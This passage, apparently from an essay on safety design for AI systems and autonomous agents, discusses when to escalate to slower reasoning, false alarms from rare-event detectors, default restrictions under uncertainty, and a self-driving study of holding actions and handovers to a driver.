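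Delay later became a reason against automatic escalation more generally. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes how, in December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. Conversations showing distress already went to the fast model by then, so the change probably affected them little. The Decoder points out that reasoning models can take several minutes to answer and that most users don't want to wait. This is probably why OpenAI had added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. In 2026, OpenAI let users with access to its model picker turn automatic switching on or off. A designer who makes search mandatory for safety has to decide whether such settings can override the rule.

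### False alarms and missing context

A rule that applies only in certain situations needs a detector for them, and when those situations are rare, most of the detector's alarms are false. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the messages that indicate an emergency and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1 message in 10,000 is a real case, a million messages produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives for this reason and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

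Whether 100 false alarms per real case is too many depends on what an alarm does. If it starts a few seconds of extra reasoning, the system slows down for about 1% of messages, which is acceptable. If it also changes the tone of the conversation, it affects thousands of people who didn't need the change. So the same detector can be reliable enough to trigger a search but far too unreliable to trigger a refusal or a call to a relative.

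Designers can also reduce missed cases by giving the detector more information. Turley described routing messages one at a time, which suggests the detector could miss a question that looks harmless on its own but means something different after an earlier conversation about suicide. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

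When the detector remains unsure, the designers have to choose a default. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT defaults to the restricted version meant for people under 18 when it can't establish a user's age with confidence, and adults can verify their age to lift the restrictions. A mistake is then usually an inconvenience that the user can correct.

### Something safe to do while thinking

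Every remedy that leads to more searching assumes that the agent can safely take time to search. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, study when an agent should take an *identity action*, which leaves it in the same state while it deliberates. A parked delivery robot has such an action, but a car in moving traffic doesn't, because its surroundings change even if it brakes.

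A simple condition shows when mandatory search does more harm than good. Let p be the true probability that the fast policy's action causes an injury, d the chance that search reveals the danger in time to avoid it, and q the probability that the pause itself causes an equally serious injury. Searching reduces the total danger only if

p · d > q.

If d is 0.9, the pause must carry a risk below 0.9% when p is 0.01, and below 0.009% when p is 0.0001. A rule of always searching before changing lanes could therefore protect people at a quiet junction but endanger them on a motorway.

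Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, designed a self-driving system around holding actions and fallbacks. Its navigation program assumes that the road is clear. A supervising controller maintains a probability for each kind of obstacle, and when one is probably in the way, it suspends navigation and starts the matching handler. One handler passes a parked car, another cautiously passes a stop-and-go garbage truck, and a third waits for an unpredictable pedestrian to move. If the type of obstacle is uncertain, the controller can wait or edge forward to gather more information. If no handler fits, it gives control to the driver.

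The researchers simulated a route with 12 obstacles, three of which the system couldn't recognize.

| Available handlers | Collisions or endless waits | Time driven autonomously | Handovers to the driver | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750 s |
| Driver and parked cars | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700 s |
| Driver, parked cars and stop-and-go vehicles | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 650 s |
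| Driver and all three obstacle types | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 600 s |

The driver alone was enough to prevent every incident, and the specialized handlers then made the trip faster and less dependent on a person. The simulation assumes that the driver can deal with anything, so it can't show how often a real one would fail. But it suggests that designers can provide a safe fallback first, then add faster ways of handling particular dangers as they learn to recognize them.

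The fallback works only under certain conditions. Svegliato and colleagues prove that their handlers always succeed, assuming the car can stop to avoid a collision and wait until the obstacle moves. Transferring control safely to and from the driver takes 8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 111 meters in that time, so it must either stop first or recognize the obstacle from further away. If it can do neither, the fast policy has to handle the danger alone, and the designers have to run the search on similar situations during training.
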